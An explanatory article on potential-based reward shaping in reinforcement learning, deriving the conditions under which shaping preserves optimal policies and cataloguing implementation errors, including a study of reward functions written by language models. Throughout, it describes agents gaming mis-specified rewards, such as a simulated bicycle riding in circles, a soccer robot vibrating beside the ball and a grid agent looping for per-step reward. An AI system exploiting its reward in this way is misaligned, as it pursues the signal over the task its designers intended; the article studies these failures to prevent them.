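# Do automatically constructed shaping potentials keep the policy invariance guarantee?

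## What does the policy invariance guarantee promise, and on what conditions?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The designer of a task decides what earns reward, and for many tasks the natural choice is a sparse reward. For example, a robot might receive 1 for reaching its destination and nothing for the thousands of movements before that. An agent that begins by moving at random may never reach the destination, and then it has nothing to learn from. A common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds extra reward for signs of progress, trains the agent on the sum of the two rewards, and then judges it on the original reward alone.

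Extra reward can also make the agent learn the wrong behaviour, because the agent learns to maximise whatever reward it receives. Potential-based reward shaping is meant to prevent this. The designer assigns every situation a number, called its potential, and gives extra reward only for changes in that number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of extra reward does not change which policies are best for the task. They also gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. Designers now often use software to build potentials. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that take the potential from the agent's own unfinished estimates, and others in which a vision-language model (a model that processes both images and text) helps to revise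 it during training. Whether the theorem covers such potentials depends on a few conditions, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The agent and its return

The standard mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a discount factor, and a reward function. A state contains enough information that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action. At every step the agent observes the state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state.

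The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A trajectory is one run through states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. A task can have several optimal policies, and policy invariance means that adding the extra reward leaves the whole set of them unchanged.

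An agent picks an action by comparing action values. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. If the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, the best action stays the same.

The critic is the part of the agent that estimates these values. Most critics learn by bootstrapping, which means the critic moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state, without waiting for the full return. Many tasks run in episodes. At the end of an episode there is no next state to estimate, so the learning algorithm counts the value there as zero.

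The base reward defines the task. A shaping reward is any reward the designer adds to it during training, and a bonus is a shaping reward that does not have the form the theorem requires. Bonuses have led agents to learn unintended behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style survey, gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

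Klassen reduces the bicycle example to a small chain of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever gains 1 per round trip, and without discounting its total eventually exceeds the 100. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the way to the goal and adds the change in potential to each reward, a step forward still gives +2, but a step back gives −4. A round trip then totals −2, as in the original task.

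### The theorem in both directions

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. A shaping reward is in difference form if, for a step from state s to state s′, it equals

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In words, the agent receives γ times the potential on arrival and pays back the potential on departure.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping rewards in difference form never change the set of optimal policies, for any potential and any environment. They also proved that this form is necessary, because without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may produce suboptimal policies. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) put this second result in terms of an adversary: for every shaping reward not in difference form, there is an environment where an agent can exploit it and the optimal policy changes.

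The converse still allows a bonus outside the difference form to preserve the optimal policy in a particular task. For example, a single bonus of 1 does no harm in a task where the best route beats every other by 100. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies in one given task, and that set is wider than the difference form. A designer who departs from the difference form therefore loses the guarantee that holds without knowledge of the environment, and has to show that the optimal policy is preserved in the task at hand.

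Knowing which moves are impossible, without knowing how actions work in the environment, usually gives the designer no new safe forms of shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the difference form is still the only safe one even if the designer knows, for instance, that an agent on a grid cannot jump diagonally. This result requires that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could in principle lead to each.

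### Why the potentials cancel

The proof of the sufficient half uses a cancellation called telescoping. In an episode of N steps, the potentials Φ_0, Φ_1, …, Φ_N can be any numbers, one for each moment. On the step from moment n to moment n+1, the agent receives γΦ_(n+1) − Φ_n on top of the base reward. With three steps, the shaping rewards enter the return as follows. The last column uses the arbitrary potentials 0.2, −7, 40 and 3, with γ = 0.9.

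| Step | Shaping reward | Weight in the return | Contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ_1 − Φ_0 | 1 | γΦ_1 − Φ_0 | −6.5 |
| 1 | γΦ_2 − Φ_1 | γ | γ²Φ_2 − γΦ_1 | 38.7 |
| 2 | γΦ_3 − Φ_2 | γ² | γ³Φ_3 − γ²Φ_2 | −30.213 |

The terms γΦ_1 and γ²Φ_2 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ_3 − Φ_0. In the example that is 2.187 − 0.2 = 1.987, which is also the sum of the last column. The intermediate values −7 and 40 don't affect the sum.

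Nothing changes if the episode is longer or the count starts at some later step t. Every potential strictly between the start and the end enters twice with opposite signs, and so

shaped return from step t = base return from step t + γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t.

The last two terms are the boundary terms. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived this equation for the return of a whole episode. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended it to every step t and to potentials that can depend on anything. The extension works because the cancellation needs only one potential value per time step, however that value is produced.

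In tasks that never end, the term γ^(N−t)Φ_N shrinks to zero as N grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Bahrpeyma points out that the bound matters. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the potential grows by a ninth at every step, the growth exactly offsets the discounting and the term never shrinks. When γ = 1, the usual condition, which Klassen gives, is instead that every policy eventually reaches a final state from which no further reward comes.

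When the agent chooses an action at step t, shaping changes each action's value by the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t. If this expected value is the same for every action, shaping does not change how the actions rank. Forbes and colleagues prove that meeting this general condition at every step is sufficient for policy invariance. Each of the two boundary terms may depend on the action if the two dependences cancel, and Forbes and colleagues use this cancellation to convert arbitrary bonuses into safe ones.

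When the potential depends only on the state and the final potential is zero, the shaped return from state s equals the base return minus Φ(s). Klassen notes that this shift is the same for every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return in the base task also falls 0.05 short in the shaped task, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

### Five conditions

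The equation and the condition on its boundary terms yield a checklist for a construction that claims the guarantee.

1. The shaping reward is a true difference, with the same γ that the agent uses in its own return.
2. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a situation is the one credited when it arrived there.
3. The final potential is zero, or the same for every ending. (If γ is below 1 and episodes can differ in length, only zero is safe in general.)
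4. The starting potential, the one subtracted at step t, already has its value before the agent chooses its action at step t.
5. The learner can see whatever the potential depends on.

Conditions 1 and 2 make the middle terms cancel. Condition 1 fails if the designer writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts at 0.9. Each middle potential is then added in full but subtracted at nine tenths, so a tenth of it stays in the return at every visit. Parr notes that designers sometimes omit the discount in practice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, disclaims any invariance guarantee for its rewards because they do not enforce the discount correction. Condition 2 can fail when the potential is still being learned. If a state's potential is 1.5 when the agent arrives and 1.8 when it leaves, the shaping reward adds 1.5 and subtracts 1.8,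 which leaves −0.3 in the return.

The condition on endings was the last to be recognized. Suppose an agent can leave a room by either of two exits, with γ = 1. The first exit gives a base reward of 1 and has a final potential of 0. The second gives 0.5 and has a final potential of 0.8. The room's potential is subtracted in both cases, so it can be ignored. The shaped returns are then 1 for the first exit and 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for the second, so the agent learns to take the worse exit even though the shaping reward is exactly a difference of potentials.

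Grześ gave an example with larger numbers, in which one exit has reward 0 and potential 1000 and another has reward 100 and potential 10. Shaping makes the agent prefer the exit with reward 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, which covers practically every discount factor in use. He explains that the agent can't affect the starting potential, but its earlier actions affect which final state it reaches.

Shaping preserves the optimal policy if the final state's potential counts as zero and the agent still receives the last shaping reward, which then equals −Φ of the state it leaves. This takes back everything the agent has accumulated from shaping on the way. Two other plausible fixes do not work. Ng and colleagues required that no shaping reward flow out of a goal state, but Grześ objects that this is irrelevant because the agent takes no actions there, and the goal's potential enters through the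 step into the goal. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on that step, but this only moves the problem one state back. If a short corridor leads to each of two exits, and the wrong corridor has potential 0.8 while the other has 0, an agent that enters the wrong corridor keeps the 0.8.

The rule applies to each trajectory separately. If a training run stops after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops is an ending in Grześ's sense, so its potential must count as zero for that run. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it and continue.

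This rule has a drawback. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes agents whose reward comes from a small automaton that tracks how much of the task they have completed. All its final potentials are zero, so the shaping cannot distinguish a good ending from a bad one, and moving into any ending earns positive shaping reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately uses nonzero final potentials, because shaping that cancels completely gives the agent no lasting push to explore in the right direction. The shaped task may then have a different optimal policy. The complete method is designed so that the agent still learns an optimal policy for the original task, but this depends on a separate argument rather than the 1999 theorem.

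Condition 4 holds automatically when the potential is a function of the state, since the agent is already in the state when it decides. It can fail when the potential also depends on the action. If Φ is 2 for turning left and 0 for turning right, shaping subtracts 2 more from the reward for turning left, so the agent will turn right even where left is better by 1.

The last condition, on what the learner can observe, is the least obvious, because the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory even without it. Breaking it introduces errors through the critic. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, but the potential also depends on which action the agent took, and is 1 on arrival after the first and 0 after the second. A critic whose input is only the state gives both arrivals the same value. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the critic learns to subtract the average potential,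 0.5, from the state's value. With γ = 0.9, bootstrapping then credits the first action with 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 too much and the second with 0.45 too little. Both errors would vanish if the critic's input included the previous action.

According to Bahrpeyma, if the potential depends only on a clock, adding the clock to the state is enough to keep the guarantee. If it depends on the agent's network weights or memory contents, the guarantee holds at best for a vast, ever-changing state that includes them all, and he warns against presenting that result as invariance in the original task.

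### The waiting example

In a small example, an agent next to the goal can either finish, which gives a base reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives a base reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The agent's current state has potential Φ = 1.5, the terminal state has potential 0, and γ = 0.9.

Under shaping, finishing gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and waiting gives 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.15. An agent that waits once and then finishes gets a discounted total of −0.15 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.6. An agent that waits forever gets −0.15 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.15/(1 − 0.9) = −1.5.

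| Behaviour | Base return | Shaped return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Every policy's return falls by the same 1.5, the potential of their shared start state. Finishing at once is still best, by the same margin as before, even though the immediate reward for waiting, −0.15, is higher than the one for finishing, −0.5. The theorem is about returns, so looking at single rewards in a training log can easily give the wrong impression.

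The example also shows why condition 3 has its proviso about γ. Suppose the final potential were −2 instead of 0, which is still the same for all endings because there is only one. Finishing now would yield 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 1.5 = −2.3, while waiting forever would still yield −1.5 because the agent never reaches the ending. The best policy would now be to wait forever. The boundary term is γ^(N−t) times the final potential, so when γ < 1 the agent can shrink it by delaying the end. A common non-zero final potential cancels out of the comparison between policies only if γ = 1 or episodes have a fixed length.

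A loop of k steps that begins and ends in a state s contributes (γ^k − 1)Φ(s) in shaping reward, discounted to the start of the loop. For γ = 1 this is zero, as in Klassen's bicycle chain, and Parr uses this fact as the intuition behind the theorem. The theorem is commonly explained by saying that a loop earns no shaping reward, but this is wrong for smaller γ. In the example above, one step of waiting contributes −0.15, a small loss.

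With a negative potential, waiting earns a positive shaping reward. *Reward Machines* contains a worked case with γ = 0.9 in which the agent collects 0.09 per step for idling before it has fetched a coffee and 0.1 per step for idling afterwards, yet the optimal policy is unchanged. The waiting example shows why if its state has potential −1.5 instead of 1.5. Waiting then earns +0.15 a step, and an agent that waits for ever collects 1.5 in total. But an agent that finishes at once collects the same 1.5 of shaping reward plus the base reward of 1, for a return of 2.5. Bahrpeyma stresses that, for every γ, the discounted sum of shaping rewards comes to the same boundary term for every policy, so no policy can raise its return by looping. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) states that no cycle yields a net benefit.

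### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, not how quickly an agent finds one or how it behaves while learning. The waiting example shows that shaping can slow an agent down. Suppose a critic starts with estimates of zero for both actions, the agent always chooses the action with the higher estimate, and each update fully replaces the old estimate. Without shaping, the agent settles on finishing after one attempt, because the estimate for finishing rises to 1 and the estimate for waiting can never exceed 0.9. With shaping, the first attempt at finishing lowers its estimate to −0.5. The estimate for waiting is still higher after one try (−0.15), two (−0.285) and three (−0.4065). It falls to about −0.516 only after the fourth, and from then on the agent finishes. The agent needs these extra tries to correct the potential of 1.5, which overestimates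 the state's true value of 1.

A good potential can speed up learning. Ng and colleagues suggested setting the potential equal to the optimal value of each state, where that value is known. All optimal values in the shaped task are then zero, so a critic initialized at zero is already correct. In practice, one has to approximate the optimal values. As Klassen presents it, their test problem was a grid on which every move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They roughly estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. Forbes and colleagues report that this kind of shaping made the agent learn the grid faster.

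Parr's slides say that a terrible potential slows convergence and wastes exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. This is less reassuring in practice, since training always has to stop at some point. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, compared two potential-based shaping schemes on one small grid. One made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With the other, learning became steadier and the agent reached the optimum. This is a single ablation, and it does not contradict the theorem, which is about the shaped task and does not guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will solve it.

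## Which added rewards look potential-based but are not?

An added reward built from a sensible potential can still lose the policy invariance guarantee, because a small change to the shaping formula leaves terms in the return that should have cancelled. Choosing a better potential does not fix this. Most of these mistakes involve a single line of code, and you can work out from the algebra which wrong behaviour each one encourages.

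### The missing discount

The easiest slip to overlook is to write the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for an agent that discounts. This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is in difference form, so it does not change which policies are optimal. The remaining term does not cancel out of the return, so it rewards the agent each time it visits a state with high potential.

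In the waiting example, finishing still gives 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Waiting now gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 instead of −0.15, so waiting forever is worth 0 and the agent never finishes.

A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward for staying in that state falls from 0.15 to 0.015 per step, but it is also discounted ten times more slowly, so the total for waiting forever is (1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = Φ in both cases. The agent therefore finishes only if the state's potential is below its true value of 1. If the potential equals the true value, finishing and waiting forever are both worth exactly 0, so a policy that never completes the task is also optimal.

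The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is correct when γ = 1, as in the chain of states that Klassen uses to explain the bicycle experiment. A designer who copies such an example into a discounted task unknowingly adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. A smaller extra reward appears when the shaping code and the agent use different discount factors. If the code uses 0.99 and someone later tunes the agent's γ to 0.95, the extra reward is 0.04Φ(s′) per step, which has a discounted total of 0.8Φ(s) if the agent stays in state s indefinitely.

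Plain differences also appear in benchmark code. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of navigation tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives (D_last − D_now)β at each step, where D is its distance from the goal. The documentation calls β a discount factor, but β multiplies both distances, so it only scales the reward and does not replace γ. The potential is −βD, which is negative, so omitting γ adds a penalty of (1 − γ)βD_now for every step the agent spends away from the goal. This penalty makes the agent hurry more than γ alone would. The benchmark treats the distance reward as part of the task, so it does not need policy invariance. A researcher who regards reaching the goal as the real task, and the distance reward as shaping, can't rely on the theorem.

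### Progress that only counts forwards

Some designers reward the agent for getting closer to the goal but don't punish it for moving away, because punishment might discourage exploration. They do this by replacing the shaping reward F with max(0, F). Suppose state A has potential 0, state B has potential 1, and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B gives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back should give 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, but the maximum turns this into 0. Each round trip therefore earns 0.9, whereas the original F would give 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0 after discounting.

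If the goal is one step beyond B and gives a base reward of 1, an agent that goes to B and then to the goal gets 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever gets 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, so a base reward of 1 is too small to make finishing the better choice.

The classic case is a bicycle that rode in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a particular place. Their reward counted only movement towards the goal, so a circle with a radius of 20 metres, which takes the bicycle up to 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back, counts as 40 metres of progress on every lap. They recognised that their reward function had encouraged the circling.

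Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different explanation, in which the designer adds a reward for balancing and the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Such a reward would also produce circles. If staying upright earns 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, riding on indefinitely is worth 10, so a turn with a 20 per cent risk of a fall has an expected loss of 2, which a goal reward of 1 doesn't offset. But the quoted account by Randløv and Alstrøm supports the one-sided progress reward as the actual cause.

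The bonus for touching the ball, mentioned earlier, caused a similar error. In the 1999 paper's version, which Forbes and colleagues retell, a soccer robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate rapidly. If a touch earns 0.1, γ = 0.99 and the robot touches the ball every second step, the touches are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5. Even an immediate goal, with a reward of 1, is worth less. To make the bonus potential-based, the designer would give a high potential to being in contact with the ball. The robot would then lose on breaking contact what it had gained on making it.

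The slides from Brown University mention balancing the sizes of the rewards as a possible fix for the bicycle example, but call it tricky in practice. The soccer example shows why, since the reward for a touch would have to be below about 0.02 to make vibrating worth less than an immediate goal, and that limit changes with γ and with how fast the robot can move.

### Scores, milestones and penalties

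Another common design adds a heuristic score directly at every step instead of taking differences. In the waiting example, adding the potential of the arrival state gives 1 for finishing and 1.5 for each step of waiting, or a discounted total of 15 for waiting forever. Finishing is then the better choice only if the designer multiplies the score by a coefficient below 1/15. The plain difference is a milder case of this error, since it equals correct shaping plus the raw score multiplied by 1 − γ.

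A negative score has the opposite effect, because it penalizes every step, which makes any way of ending the episode more attractive. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 per step, the goal is six steps away and gives 1, and a hazard next to the agent ends the episode with a base reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted step penalties on the way to the goal total about −2.34 and the goal adds 0.59, for a return of about −1.75. Stepping into the hazard gives −1.5. In the base task, the goal gives 0.59 and the hazard −1, so adding the score makes the agent prefer the hazard to the goal.

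A milestone bonus is a reward for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up a key. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that giving the bonus only once per episode prevents repeated collection but can still change which trajectory the agent prefers. Suppose the agent can reach a goal worth 1 in five steps, or in eight steps with a detour past a key it does not need. With γ = 0.9, the direct route returns 0.656 and the detour 0.478. A bonus of 0.3 for the key, collected on the third step, adds 0.243 to the detour's return and makes it the better route.

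A one-time bonus can only reverse a preference between routes whose base returns differ by less than the bonus, or by less than the sum of the bonuses if there are several. A designer who knows that every bad route falls well short of the best one may reasonably accept that risk. Repeated bonuses are limited only by their discounted total over an endless episode, and they favour trajectories that delay the end.

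Milestone rewards can also be written as differences in potential. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential is 0 before the agent holds the key and 0.3 afterwards. The agent then receives 0.27 for picking up the key, loses 0.03 on each later step before the last, and loses 0.3 on the last step. Discounted to the start, these amounts sum to zero on any route. The ordinary milestone bonus includes the initial reward but not the later deductions.

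Ng and colleagues built a potential of this kind for a grid where the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then the goal, making five subgoals. Their first estimate was Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where n is the number of subgoals accomplished and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. They enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had picked up. Without that record, the potential would depend on something the learner couldn't see, which is the fifth condition on the checklist.

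A stagnation penalty is a negative reward for steps without progress. It is harmless in the waiting example, where waiting is a mistake anyway, but it does harm where waiting is correct. Suppose a gate opens after three steps and passing through it then earns 1, while a side exit gives 0.5 at once. With γ = 0.9, waiting for the gate is worth 0.729. Penalties of 0.1 for each idle step total 0.271 after discounting and reduce this to 0.458, so the agent takes the side exit.

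The difference form already penalizes idling. An agent that stays in a state with potential Φ loses (1 − γ)Φ per step, so a designer who wants a penalty of 0.1 for each idle step at the gate can give the place in front of it a potential of 1. Taking the side exit then also carries a penalty of 1, because the agent loses the potential when it leaves. Waiting for the gate now returns −0.271 and taking the side exit returns −0.5, which preserves the original margin of 0.229.

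### Clipping and normalisation

A shaping reward can be potential-based when the designer's code computes it but not when the learner receives it. Many training programs adjust rewards to keep their size manageable, and doing this after shaping changes the potential terms that should cancel.

Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Suppose four states have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agent climbs them one at a time and then drops from the top to the bottom in one step, and γ = 0.9. The shaping rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −3, which add up to zero after discounting. If the program clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the three positive rewards stay the same but the −3 becomes −1, so each loop has a discounted total of 1.458. The agent can then collect reward by going round in circles, as it can when the designer rewards only positive progress. Clipping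 is especially likely to cause this when progress is gradual and setbacks are sudden, as when a robot slowly stacks blocks and then knocks them over.

Normalisation divides rewards by a measure of their typical size. Dividing by a fixed positive number is safe, since Ng and colleagues count positive linear transformations among the changes that preserve optimal policies. But training programs usually estimate the typical size as they run, so the divisor changes from step to step. If the divisor is 1 when the agent enters a state with potential 1.5, and 1.25 when it leaves, the agent gains 1.5 and loses only 1.2, so 0.3 stays in the return. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation, replay buffers and bootstrapped critics among the parts of a modern training pipeline with which the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The error is likely to be largest early in training, or when the agent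 first finds a large reward and the estimate jumps.

Some normalisers also subtract a running average, which can do more damage than the division. In the waiting example, the correctly shaped rewards are −0.5 for finishing and −0.15 for waiting. If the running average is −0.3, subtracting it changes these to −0.2 and +0.15. Waiting forever is then worth 1.5, compared with −0.2 for finishing, so the agent stops finishing even though its shaping code is correct.

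Whether this happens depends on the order of operations. If the program clips and normalises only the base reward and adds the shaping reward afterwards, the potentials cancel exactly. Clipping or normalising the base reward may still alter the task, with or without shaping.

### Time limits

Most training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps even if the agent has not finished. Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero at such a cut-off is correct if the critic counts the value after the cut-off as zero, as it would at a true ending. Many programs instead bootstrap past the cut-off, so the critic uses its own estimate of the last state's value as if the episode had continued. In that case, the last state must keep its usual potential.

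The reason is that the critic's estimate already contains the potential. If the base value of the last state is V, a well-trained critic in the shaped task estimates V − Φ(s_N). With base reward r on the last step, the critic's target is

r + γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1)) + γ[V − Φ(s_N)] = r + γV − Φ(s_(N−1)).

The shaped target should equal the unshaped target minus the potential of the departure state. If the program sets the final potential to zero, the shaping reward loses its γΦ(s_N) term, but the discounted critic estimate still contains −γΦ(s_N), so the target is too low by γΦ(s_N). If the program keeps the final potential but the critic's estimate of future value is zero, the target is too high by the same amount.

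In the waiting example, if the agent waits on the last step before a cut-off, the critic's correct estimate for the state is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

| How the critic treats the cut-off | Final potential | Target for waiting | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a true ending | 0 | −1.5 | none |
| As a true ending | 1.5 | −0.15 | 1.35 too high |
| Bootstraps past it | 1.5 | −0.6 | none |
| Bootstraps past it | 0 | −1.95 | 1.35 too low |

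Finishing is worth −0.5 in every row, so the second row changes the agent's behaviour by making it look better to wait until the time limit than to finish. An agent that can see the clock will prefer to let time run out whenever three or fewer steps remain. More generally, this combination rewards the agent for being in a promising state when time runs out, whether or not it completes the task.

The error in the last row happens to discourage waiting. With a negative potential, such as minus the distance to the goal, the sign flips and the error rewards the agent for being far from the goal at the cut-off. The effect can be large even when cut-offs are rare. If one transition in a hundred is a cut-off and γ = 0.99, the average error per step for an agent that stays in one state is about 0.01Φ, but bootstrapping accumulates it to about 0.99Φ, nearly the whole potential.

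### Reward code written by language models

Language models now write reward functions as code, and these functions resemble the ones human designers write. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests this on 13 tasks. Nine are grid worlds in which an agent with a limited view has to find keys, open doors or avoid lava, and four involve simulated robots that reach or run. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of each task and wrote a Python function to compute the reward. An agent then trained on that reward with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm.

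The researchers compared a single attempt by the model with a refined version. For the refined version, they trained the agent briefly, reported the results and suspected faults to the model, and let it revise the code up to three times. They also trained agents with no shaping, with hand-written bonuses, and with a novelty bonus. They ran most conditions with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes among the last 100 of 3,000 in five of the grid worlds.

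| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 grid | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Extra reward greatly helped where the agent otherwise almost never succeeded, but it lowered the average where the unshaped agent already did reasonably well. The lower averages alone do not prove that shaping changed the optimal policy, because slower learning could produce the same result after 3,000 episodes, and results on LavaGap varied widely between runs. In FourRooms, the hand-written bonuses did worse than the model's, so the loss there did not come from having a model write the code.

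A much clearer failure occurred in the larger DoorKey task, where the model had written a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to move in circles, as the bicycle agent had nearly three decades earlier. It accumulated a high reward but succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes. The agents in these grid worlds used γ = 0.99, so a reward of 0.02 per step has a discounted value of up to 2 for an agent that never stops, twice that of an immediate goal reward of 1.

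The researchers call this pattern reward flooding. Their audit of the generated code also found functions that misread the environment, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions, and a few whose bonuses were too small to matter. The audit is qualitative, so it supports the claim that these failures recur but doesn't establish how common they are in model-written code generally.

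Success on the larger DoorKey task depended almost entirely on which reward function the model wrote. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 percentage points across ten seeds with one function, and 47.5 points across ten functions with one seed. In a fuller experiment that crossed five functions with five seeds, the choice of function accounted for 96 per cent of the variance, with an interval from 66 to 100 per cent.

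Much of the benefit of refinement came from warning the model about known mistakes. When the researchers gave the model only the success rate and mean reward and asked it to improve the function, the refined functions succeeded in 68.6 per cent of episodes on the larger DoorKey grid and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common failures, such as rewards that accumulate, raised these rates to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The researchers then added the same warnings and a full description of the interface to the one-attempt version, and tested it with Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With a single attempt, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 91.1 per cent of episodes on DoorKey and 84.2 per cent on KeyCorridor, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99.5 and 62.7 per cent. None of the six further gains from refinement was statistically significant after correction for multiple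 comparisons.

An automatic alarm for reward flooding was less reliable. It went off when the mean shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 0.2. The running and hopping robots have no success criterion, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The alarm therefore went off in every round, and the model removed parts of the reward that had been working. In a small test with three seeds on KeyCorridor, the success rate rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers switched the alarm off.

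The researchers give two reasons besides the missing discount correction why their generated rewards carry no invariance guarantee. The model was not required to write the rewards in difference form, and they may include terms such as stagnation penalties. The hand-written rewards were also bonuses, so the experiment cannot show how many of the failures a difference-form rule would have prevented.

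The interface would have allowed such a rule. Each generated function could store the previous potential in a small memory during an episode, and it received separate signals for true endings and time limits. But it did not receive the agent's γ. To write correct shaping, a model would have had to hard-code 0.99, and the guarantee would have failed once someone changed the agent's γ. The memory also allowed one-time bonuses. The agent's view of the grid did not include this memory, so the agent could not always tell which bonuses it had already collected.

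## Does a potential that is still being learned keep the guarantee?

Most automatic methods revise the potential while the agent trains, so a state's potential may be 1.5 early in training and 0.4 later. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends it to potentials that change over time, provided the code uses the right version of the potential in each term. That condition is easy to break, and if the agent learns from stored experience, the designer also has to decide what to do with rewards computed from old versions.

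### Where the changing values come from

Ng and colleagues suggested using each state's optimal value as the potential. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) explain why this potential is ideal. An action's expected shaped reward then equals its optimal value minus the value of the best action in that state, so the best action earns zero on average and every other action immediately earns a negative amount. In the waiting example, the state's optimal value is 1. With Φ = 1, finishing gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and waiting gives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent can recognise the mistake as soon as it makes it. With Φ = 1.5, waiting had the higher immediate reward.

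Zou and colleagues present this as a theorem that the potential is optimal for credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Their proof establishes the signs of the expected rewards, and they argue informally that these signs lead to faster learning. When outcomes are random, a single reward for a good action can still be negative, so the agent has to average over several attempts.

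A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, so automatic methods use estimates. Bahrpeyma describes a 2010 method by Grześ and Kudenko in which the agent learns the values of a simplified task that merges groups of states into single states, then uses those values as potentials in the full task. The simplified task is easier to learn, so its values become useful earlier.

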